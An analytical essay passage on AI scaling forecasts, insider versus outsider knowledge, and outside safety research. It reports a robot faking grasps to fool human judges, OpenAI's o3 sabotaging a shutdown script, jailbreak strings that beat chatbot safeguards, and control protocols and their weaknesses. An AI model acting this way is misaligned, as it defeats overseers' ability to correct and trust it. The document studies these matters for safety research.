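The growth rate was less secure, because it was estimated from only 15 systems and the series ended with AlphaGo Zero, which had used far more compute than almost anything else of its time. Anyone who extrapolated the 3.4-month doubling time would have expected the largest training run in May 2020 to use over 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much. Growth was still very fast, with a doubling time of a little under five months from AlexNet to GPT-3. A later estimate based on more systems was 6.2 months for 2012 to mid-2021.

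Under the heading *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth in compute mainly to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. They thought the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so there was plenty of room for growth to continue. They also wrote that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas. In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, with little effect from the periods when AI was out of fashion.

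A reader could have learned from this that labs were betting on scale and had room to bet more, but not what to scale. The main example was a Go program, and the transformer appeared in an appendix of important results that had used only modest amounts of compute. OpenAI announced GPT-1 less than a month later.

Outsiders could do serious work with OpenAI's compute figures as soon as OpenAI released them. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) summarised the findings a day later. Within two months, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) estimated how long the trend could last and concluded that it would soon become unaffordable. If compute grows tenfold each year and prices stay the same, $5 million worth of hardware becomes $50 billion worth in four years. Carey was right that the rate couldn't continue for long.

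### Gwern after GPT-3

Gwern Branwen, the pseudonymous writer, had read the papers on scaling and experimented with GPT-2 before GPT-3 came out, but he still expected the improvements to slow down. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), he wrote that GPT-3's continued gains had surprised most people, "including myself". He had seen several large language models from other labs, including Google's Meena and T5, as signs that the curves were starting to bend. He had expected that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters.

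He also said that when he first became interested in AI, between 2004 and 2010, the arguments for scaling had seemed like numerology to him, because nobody had a general learning method that could use the extra computation. By 2020 he thought he had been wrong.

His main argument was about what a model must learn to predict text better. He described the stages using rough figures for the loss in bits per character.

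| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and where spaces fall |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | A few sentences at a time that sound human |
| About 0.7 | To predict text as well as a person can |

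Early progress is easy because common patterns appear in almost every sentence. Later errors are revealing but rare, so a model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman named Janelle gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses between "he" and "she". Other remaining errors include losing track of who is alive, not knowing that ice cream freezes in a freezer, and failing to follow the plans of a dozen scheming characters. Gwern argued that a model that predicted all of this as well as a person would have to understand it.

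The idea that text prediction requires intelligence predates GPT-3. In 2006 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter set up a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia, on the grounds that compressing text well requires understanding it. Gwern had known such arguments for years but didn't find them convincing, because even if a very low loss implied intelligence, reaching that loss might take more text than exists, an impossibly large model or an entirely different architecture. GPT-3 persuaded him that these obstacles were further away than he had thought.

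He mistakenly calculated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits and the second is in nats, which use natural logarithms. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter. If anything, the correction strengthens his argument, because a smaller improvement in loss had brought all the new abilities.

In a footnote he guessed that matching human prediction by scale alone would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. At OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, labs would reach that in 2027. He called this extrapolation irresponsible, and the date depends heavily on the growth rate. A doubling time of 6.2 months would push it to about 2031.

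Gwern was less successful at predicting what other labs would do. He thought Google Brain was too practical to make OpenAI's bet, and that DeepMind believed it had to invent the parts of a mind one at a time. He therefore thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. On 26 October 2020 he noted that nobody had published a model anywhere near GPT-3's size, but DeepMind was about to train Gopher privately. His description of DeepMind's past was fairly accurate, but he had no way to know that its leaders were changing their minds.

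### Cotra's biological anchors

Once the trend was visible, other researchers tried to forecast where it would lead. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated a draft report on when "transformative" AI, with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution, might arrive. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, and then when someone would be able and willing to buy that much.

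For the first step she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One starts from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds to reach the age of 32, so a human lifetime of learning comes to about 10²⁴ operations. At the high end, she estimated 10⁴¹ operations for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Other anchors fell in between and assumed a network about as complex as the brain but as inefficient at learning as other neural networks. Her central estimate of the date was around 2050.

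The range was enormous, which accurately reflected how little could be inferred from the biology. GPT-3 had already used about a third of the lowest figure. Google's PaLM passed that figure in 2022 without having anything like the abilities of an adult, so that anchor was too low.

Her forecasts of the inputs are easier to score. According to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, which a commenter quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on the price of computation and how much companies would spend, even though she was writing before the enormous data centre projects of the following years. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and Alexander puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, that would make training about 240 times more efficient instead of 4.

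She had relied mainly on one published study, which measured how much less compute researchers needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy as methods improved. It found that the requirement halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year, so her 30% was cautious even by that standard. Researchers inside the labs could see how quickly their own training methods were improving, so private information might have helped her here. In 2022 she moved her central date earlier, to about 2040.

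Cotra had better access than most outsiders because she had commented on a draft of the scaling laws paper. But the paper had been public for eight months by the time her report circulated, so seeing the draft early can't explain much of what she got right.

### Kokotajlo's scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo used Cotra's trends to make a more detailed forecast. He worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit, and had not yet joined OpenAI. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), posted on 6 August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT, is a story about each of the next five years. He wrote the most plausible version of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, and then did the same for 2023.

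The outcomes below come mostly from *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), in which Kokotajlo and an interviewer went through the story.

| Year in the story | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Training costs exceed $100 million, and revenue covers them within about a year | Right |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chip restrictions | Right, but it began in 2022 |
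| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong; the shortage grew worse |
| 2024 | Excitement about AI starts to fade | Wrong |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into political camps | Mostly wrong, though the effects are hard to measure |
| 2025 | Labs improve models by letting them work longer before answering | Right |
| 2025 | Agents emerge from training language models to play games such as Diplomacy | Right about agents, wrong about games |
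| 2026 | AI assistants become widely useful | Right |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a more systematic assessment, reached a similar result. In it, a LessWrong contributor judged 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts don't mean much. The technical predictions generally did better than the ones about society.

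Kokotajlo told Collier that he had thought about what someone could do next with existing technology. A model that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself before answering, and several such models can check one another's work. He said he had been lucky with the exact years. He also knew labs had trained agents to play games in the 2010s, and he expected them to combine this training with language models directly. Instead, labs trained language models on mathematics, programming and web research. OpenAI's leaders had made a more serious version of his mistake about games in 2017.

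Kokotajlo's forecast, made with public information, was the most successful by an outsider. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts a year later still put high-level machine intelligence in 2059. But he wrote the forecast after GPT-3, so it shows only what an outsider could predict once others had found the route.

His next major forecast overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. *AI 2027*, which he and several co-authors published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo's own organization, the AI Futures Project, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 went at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. It deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering number. Even with an error of about a third on speed, he did much better than most forecasters.

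### The lags

The next table compares the labs with outsiders, using records from the time. Each row uses the earliest outsider found who gave reasons. Negative numbers mean the outsider came first.

| View | Insiders held it | Evidence became public | Outsider argued for it | Years behind insiders | Years behind the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale in general | July 2017, Sutskever's email | December 2017, Baidu's power laws | Mid-2015, Cannell | −2 | −2.5 |
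| Scale in language models | January 2017, Shazeer's trillion-parameter goal | January 2020, OpenAI's scaling laws | Mid-2020, Gwern | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Architecture: the transformer | June 2017, Google's paper | June 2017, the same paper | Mid-2020, Gwern | 3 | 3 |
| Route: predicting text | February 2019, GPT-2 | February 2019, GPT-2 | Mid-2020, Gwern | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Some of these dates are debatable. Legg published a hardware-based forecast of AGI in 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind, so he could count as either an insider or an outsider. Moravec made a version of the scale argument even earlier, though he didn't claim that one simple learning method would be enough. The three-year lag on the transformer is the least meaningful, because thousands of researchers outside OpenAI and Google were using transformers by 2019 without writing essays about them. Even Gwern thought recurrent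 networks would probably have worked with enough compute.

The table also makes outsiders' foresight look better than it was. Cannell's row shows the earliest correct argument selected from everything written about AI, including many confident posts that nobody has since checked. With so many people guessing, somebody was likely to be right early, just as some lab was likely to choose the right route. After GPT-3, Gwern wrote that the progress of the 2010s had been easy to predict for anyone who listened to the right people, including Moravec, Legg, Sutskever and Amodei. But someone in 2010 would have had to choose between Moravec and Numenta's plan to copy the cortex without knowing which would work.

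Kokotajlo's scenario raises the same problem, because he wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop where other people were writing scenarios too. A fair test of the method would grade their scenarios as well. Insiders also made forecasts that people tend to forget. Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and some others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI to exist by now.

### What the insiders' lead rested on

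Private information gave the labs a lead of months, and perhaps a year for language models. The Dota experiments put OpenAI's staff a few months ahead in 2017. If Amodei's group had the language scaling curves soon after GPT-2 and kept them private until January 2020, secrecy could explain up to 11 of the roughly 16 months between GPT-2 and Gwern's essay. It can't explain the rest, because Gwern had read the scaling papers by the time GPT-3 appeared and still expected the gains to shrink.

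Hands-on experience helped insiders interpret their results. When a larger model disappointed Baidu's researchers, they could retune it and try again. Gwern had to compare finished models from different labs, which differed in data, design and amount of training, and the comparison made him think the curve was bending. OpenAI's researchers had trained a series of models in the same way, so they had much better grounds for trusting the trend. Publishing the curves gave outsiders some of this advantage, but not the skill needed to build the next model, as Microsoft had found with BERT.

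Insiders were ahead on scale in general mostly because they were willing to believe results that anyone could read. Baidu's measurements and "AI and Compute" had both been public for more than two years when GPT-3 appeared, and Sutton had made the historical case in "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019. Jeremy Andrews, who runs a web consultancy, similarly argues in *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)* that the published evidence was enough to act on and that private demonstrations only added conviction. This is roughly right for 2020, but he goes too far in saying that insiders had mathematical proof. They had curves fitted to small models, and even Amodei was far from certain.

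Outsiders also risked less by believing in scaling. Cannell could publish his argument and lose nothing if it was wrong, while OpenAI had to spend several million dollars to find out whether GPT-3 would work. Its researchers needed more confidence than a reader did, or at least a funder who would accept the risk. What looks like superior foresight was therefore partly a matter of having the money to run the experiment. Even if Gwern had fully accepted the scaling laws paper in January 2020, he couldn't have trained GPT-3, which finally convinced him.

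## Doing safety research without access to the labs

Like Gwern, a safety researcher has to judge where AI is going, but they also have to choose a problem that will still matter when more powerful systems arrive, and they may spend years on the wrong one. In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this difficulty makes early work on a specific risk much less valuable than the same work done later. He called it nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take.

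Ord imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI wasn't the largest risk, that she had studied an unimportant part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

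Some early work avoids this problem. Money, political influence and committed people are useful whatever form the threat takes, and an hour spent recruiting early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Changing a movement's direction or improving one's own skills also brings benefits for longer if it happens sooner. Ord allowed for some early technical research too, because some problems need many steps in sequence, and early results can show whether a risk is credible or bring academics into the field.

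Ord's conclusion depends partly on when roughly human-level AI arrives. He cited a survey in which experts' median estimate was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. If such systems arrive around 2030, a researcher in 2014 had only about half that long, and direct work was worth more than Ord supposed.

He later added another argument for early work, from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt, which Christiano relied on in 2016. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its safety by then, so each extra year of work matters more. Even a small chance of an early arrival can therefore justify much of the effort.

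Access to a lab would have reduced the nearsightedness only a little. Ord's researcher would have learned nothing from it about whether to work on regulation instead. She could have learned more about how labs would build advanced AI, but in January 2018 OpenAI's leaders would have told her about self-play, and DeepMind's would have talked about games and simulated worlds. If this had persuaded her to raise the share of her time spent on games from 50% to 90%, the share she spent on language would have fallen from 50% to 10%. Access became much more informative in 2019, once OpenAI had GPT-2.

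### Learning from human preferences

Christiano's first major project at OpenAI remained useful when research moved from games to language. He had complained in 2016 that nobody knew how to turn human wishes into a reward that a computer could calculate. In June 2017 he, Jan Leike of DeepMind, Amodei, Legg and two others proposed a partial solution in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

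Their software showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and the person picked the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to give scores that fitted these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips, the researchers assumed that the probability of a person preferring the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

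If two clips score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, the same kind of loss used to train language models. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to earn high scores, and people compare clips of its new behaviour.

On simulated robots, 700 comparisons gave results nearly as good as training on the task's true reward. With about 900 comparisons, the team also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in under an hour, though nobody had written a reward for backflips. On Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the agent did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning at several games but beat it at a driving game, probably because people rewarded the agent for getting close to other cars before it had passed any.

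In September 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, Amodei and Radford, applied the method to a version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. People chose the best of four pieces of text. The researchers had to add a penalty, because a model trained only to please the reward model can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. For a prompt x and an answer y, the full reward was

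$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score, ρ is the probability the original model gave to the answer, π is the probability the new model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of GPT-2's writing. Models trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The people judging the summaries apparently preferred copied sentences because their accuracy was easy to check.

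OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues described in March 2022. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's. The team trained the reward model on some 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine ranked answers, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Fine-tuning the largest version took about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of what GPT-3's original training had taken.

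InstructGPT used almost the same formula for preferences as the earlier work on Atari games, but it gave each answer a single score instead of adding up scores over moments. Christiano and colleagues had not foreseen that the method would be used mainly for text. It needed only outputs that people could compare and a system that could learn from a numerical reward, and language models meet both requirements.

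Training on human feedback solved less of the problem than Christiano wanted, because people can reward only what they can judge. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot learned to place its hand between the camera and an object so that it only looked as if it was grasping the object. A system that knows far more than the people judging it will have many more ways to appear to succeed without doing the task.

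### Safe interruption

In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, about agents that people sometimes have to switch off. In one example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching is more useful. When it rains, someone has to stop the robot and carry it in. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for a completed trip and 6 for staying inside, and rain ruins half the trips. Trips then average 5, so the robot learns to stay inside even on dry days. A more capable agent might learn to keep people away from its off switch.

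Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning values an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. An interruption changes what the agent does next but not what would have been best, so under suitable conditions it leaves no lasting bias. Orseau and Armstrong proved this and showed how to modify Sarsa, a similar algorithm that does learn from interruptions, to avoid the bias.

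The proof has had little use in language models because companies normally freeze a model's parameters before customers use it, so stopping a conversation doesn't teach the model anything. The worry has lasted, though. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. But o3 must have acquired that tendency during training, so a theorem about interruptions during learning doesn't prevent it. The theorem could become useful if companies start deploying agents that keep learning.

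In 2017, an attentive reader had a clue about which work would last, which was whether it depended on a particular learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used one reinforcement learning algorithm for the robots and another for Atari, and their method worked with both. Orseau and Armstrong got different answers for two closely related algorithms, which showed that their result was sensitive to the details. Independence from the algorithm wasn't enough, though, because MIRI's decision theory also had it, but labs had no way to train a model to follow that theory.

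DeepMind researchers worked on both projects, so access to a lab doesn't explain why only one lasted. Outsiders could also have thought of learning from comparisons. Riad Akrour and colleagues in France had trained simple agents that way by 2012, and Christiano and colleagues said they followed the same basic approach.

Outsiders would have found it harder to apply the idea to language. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released only a month before they published, and OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters. But the volunteer group EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in June 2021, nine months before the InstructGPT paper. Outsiders with enough money to pay people for comparisons could have tried much of this work on a model that size.

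### How far behind outsiders are now

Nobody outside OpenAI needed its permission to study text prediction in 2019. Today's outsiders often don't know which systems exist.

| What outsiders lacked | When the lab had it | When the public got it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training finished | March 2023 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | By November 2023, when Reuters reported on a project called Q* | September 2024 | About 10 months |
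| GPT-4o's loss on OpenAI's main test data | By May 2024, when OpenAI released the model | November 2026 | At least 2½ years |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 2026, when training finished | Still unreleased on 5 November 2026 | More than 3 months |

A few people knew more than these gaps suggest. OpenAI gave more than 50 outside experts early access to GPT-4, and anyone who believed the reports about Q* could have started thinking about reasoning models in 2023. But the early reports gave few details, and researchers couldn't use them to run experiments.

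Researchers who need a model's parameters have to wait for an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer publishes. For reasoning models, the wait lasted four more months, until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Epoch compared released models, so the full gap also includes the months a closed model spends inside its lab before release.

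The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased in early November. Staff using the best of them said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so 12 is probably far too high. Even so, outsiders could not have run the same comparison, because they had never used the model.

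Published scores can show a jump without showing what caused it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had to rely partly on speculation that the company had scaled up or improved pre-training. Anthropic said it had interviewed staff and confirmed that earlier AI models hadn't contributed much to the advance. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

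### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Some outsiders now get to see such evidence. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own systems. In May 2026, it judged that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR objected to a small staff survey with badly framed questions and to an argument that overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

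On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the removed material.

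UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because banks don't choose their regulators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people can still catch a serious false claim if they choose well what to check, but their review gives much weaker assurance that nothing was missed.

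METR's most informative study so far was a separate project that began before these pledges. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. The report, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

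The main public evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster is a combined benchmark score, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

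METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled overall and the effects of each cause add up, AI alone would raise it to about 1.8 times the old rate. An earlier outside estimate, in *My picture of the present in AI*, was only 1.15 to 1.2 times. It started from engineers working 1.6 times as fast and reduced the effect because research also needs experiments, and labs also make progress by spending more on computing and data. That reasoning is sensible, and the different periods the two estimates cover explain some of the gap between them.

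In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argued that the finding shouldn't have surprised anyone. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Opus 5.5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that AI was speeding up their research. He also thought that the scores of released models alone fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models ruled this out. So an outsider who believed the companies could have reached roughly the right answer, but needed METR's access to have good grounds for believing them. Zvi says that many people changed their forecasts substantially after the report, and that Kokotajlo now treats an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline.

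Readers still can't check most of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in this report, which was about 100 pages long before redaction, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

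In January 2020 McCandlish co-wrote a public paper on how language models improve with scale. His present reason for secrecy is serious, though secrecy also protects Anthropic, which was about to go public. METR was still able to report that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

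### OpenAI's loss figures

Later in November, Jakub Pachocki, who had trained the first Dota bot and was now OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss. OpenAI had plotted GPT-4's loss in 2023 but seems to have published no comparable series for later models until then.

The test data came from OpenAI's internal code, which is more predictable than ordinary writing, so these numbers can't be compared with the 2020 scaling laws. The second column assumes natural logarithms.

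| Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began solving important open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet reached; Pachocki expects more transformative abilities |

Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Insiders had the loss curve for years but still had to build each model to find out what it could do. He wants labs to agree on limits expressed partly as losses, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. But he proposed no first limit or date (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*).

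The figures are also evidence in an old argument about whether pre-training had stopped improving. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He thinks OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from reasoning and other later training, and that pre-training began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. Outsiders who suspected a slowdown in pre-training were therefore largely right about OpenAI, but wrong if they concluded that AI as a whole was slowing down.

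Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape may be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a loss of 0.91 rises to 1.01 even though the model predicts the text equally well. This increase is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this, and outsiders can't recalculate the losses without the models and the data.

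Pachocki attributes the fast improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. METR guessed the reverse for Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic may really differ, or Pachocki and METR may be dividing the credit differently. Outsiders who want to know how soon AI will speed up its own development would need the evidence behind both claims.

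### Where an outside researcher could work

Joining a lab is still the surest way to work on the newest models, but safety research done there can also improve the lab's products. InstructGPT is a clear example, since it made language models both easier to control and much more useful commercially. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into AI. Christiano argued in January 2023 that avoiding such work would mainly have hidden what models could already do, so people would have underestimated them for longer. That is plausible, but the extra time might still have been useful to safety researchers.

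Employees may also lose the freedom to say what they know. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI dropped the condition after the press reported on it. A researcher who plans to warn the public should consider this risk before accepting a job at a lab.

A lab also tends to give its safety researchers problems that arise from its current AI designs. In 2017 that would have meant problems with agents in games. Many researchers now study how to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This method would become obsolete if a lab switched to a design that reasons in numbers nobody can read. Embedded evaluators are also drawn towards problems with current designs, because they work on one company's systems. They are better placed to check that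 company's claims than to develop methods that every company could use.

Open-weight models give researchers more freedom to experiment. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that made chatbots answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on closed models. The strings worked on GPT-3.5 in more than 80% of tests, but on Anthropic's Claude 2 in only about 2%. So findings from open models sometimes carry over to closed ones, and researchers can often check this cheaply through a company's public service. But being behind the labs matters more as progress speeds up. If the pace doubles, a researcher three months behind has missed as much progress as one six months behind had before.

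Some outside work depends little on the design of the newest model. In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, asked how a company could safely use a model that might be trying to sabotage it. They had GPT-4 write programs, some with deliberate flaws, then used the weaker but more trusted GPT-3.5 to look for suspicious ones and had people inspect a small number. Anyone could buy access to both models. The approach needs a strong model that people don't trust, a weaker one that they do, and actions that someone can check. Labs have since built similar monitoring systems. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's system in October 2026 and found several new weaknesses in three weeks.

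This last kind of work seems the best default for someone who can't or won't join a lab, provided it includes experiments on real models. It has the advantages that helped learning from human preferences survive, and it can show the researcher early that an idea is unusable.

Waiting made most sense when Ord first wrote, with decades apparently left. His reasoning now favours direct research, since the systems are much closer and researchers can see them more clearly. His later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that the evidence can't settle when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their work as a portfolio rather than around a single date. Training new researchers in 2026 would do little good if the decisive systems arrive in 2027, but a great deal if they arrive in 2040. The field can have some people preparing for each.
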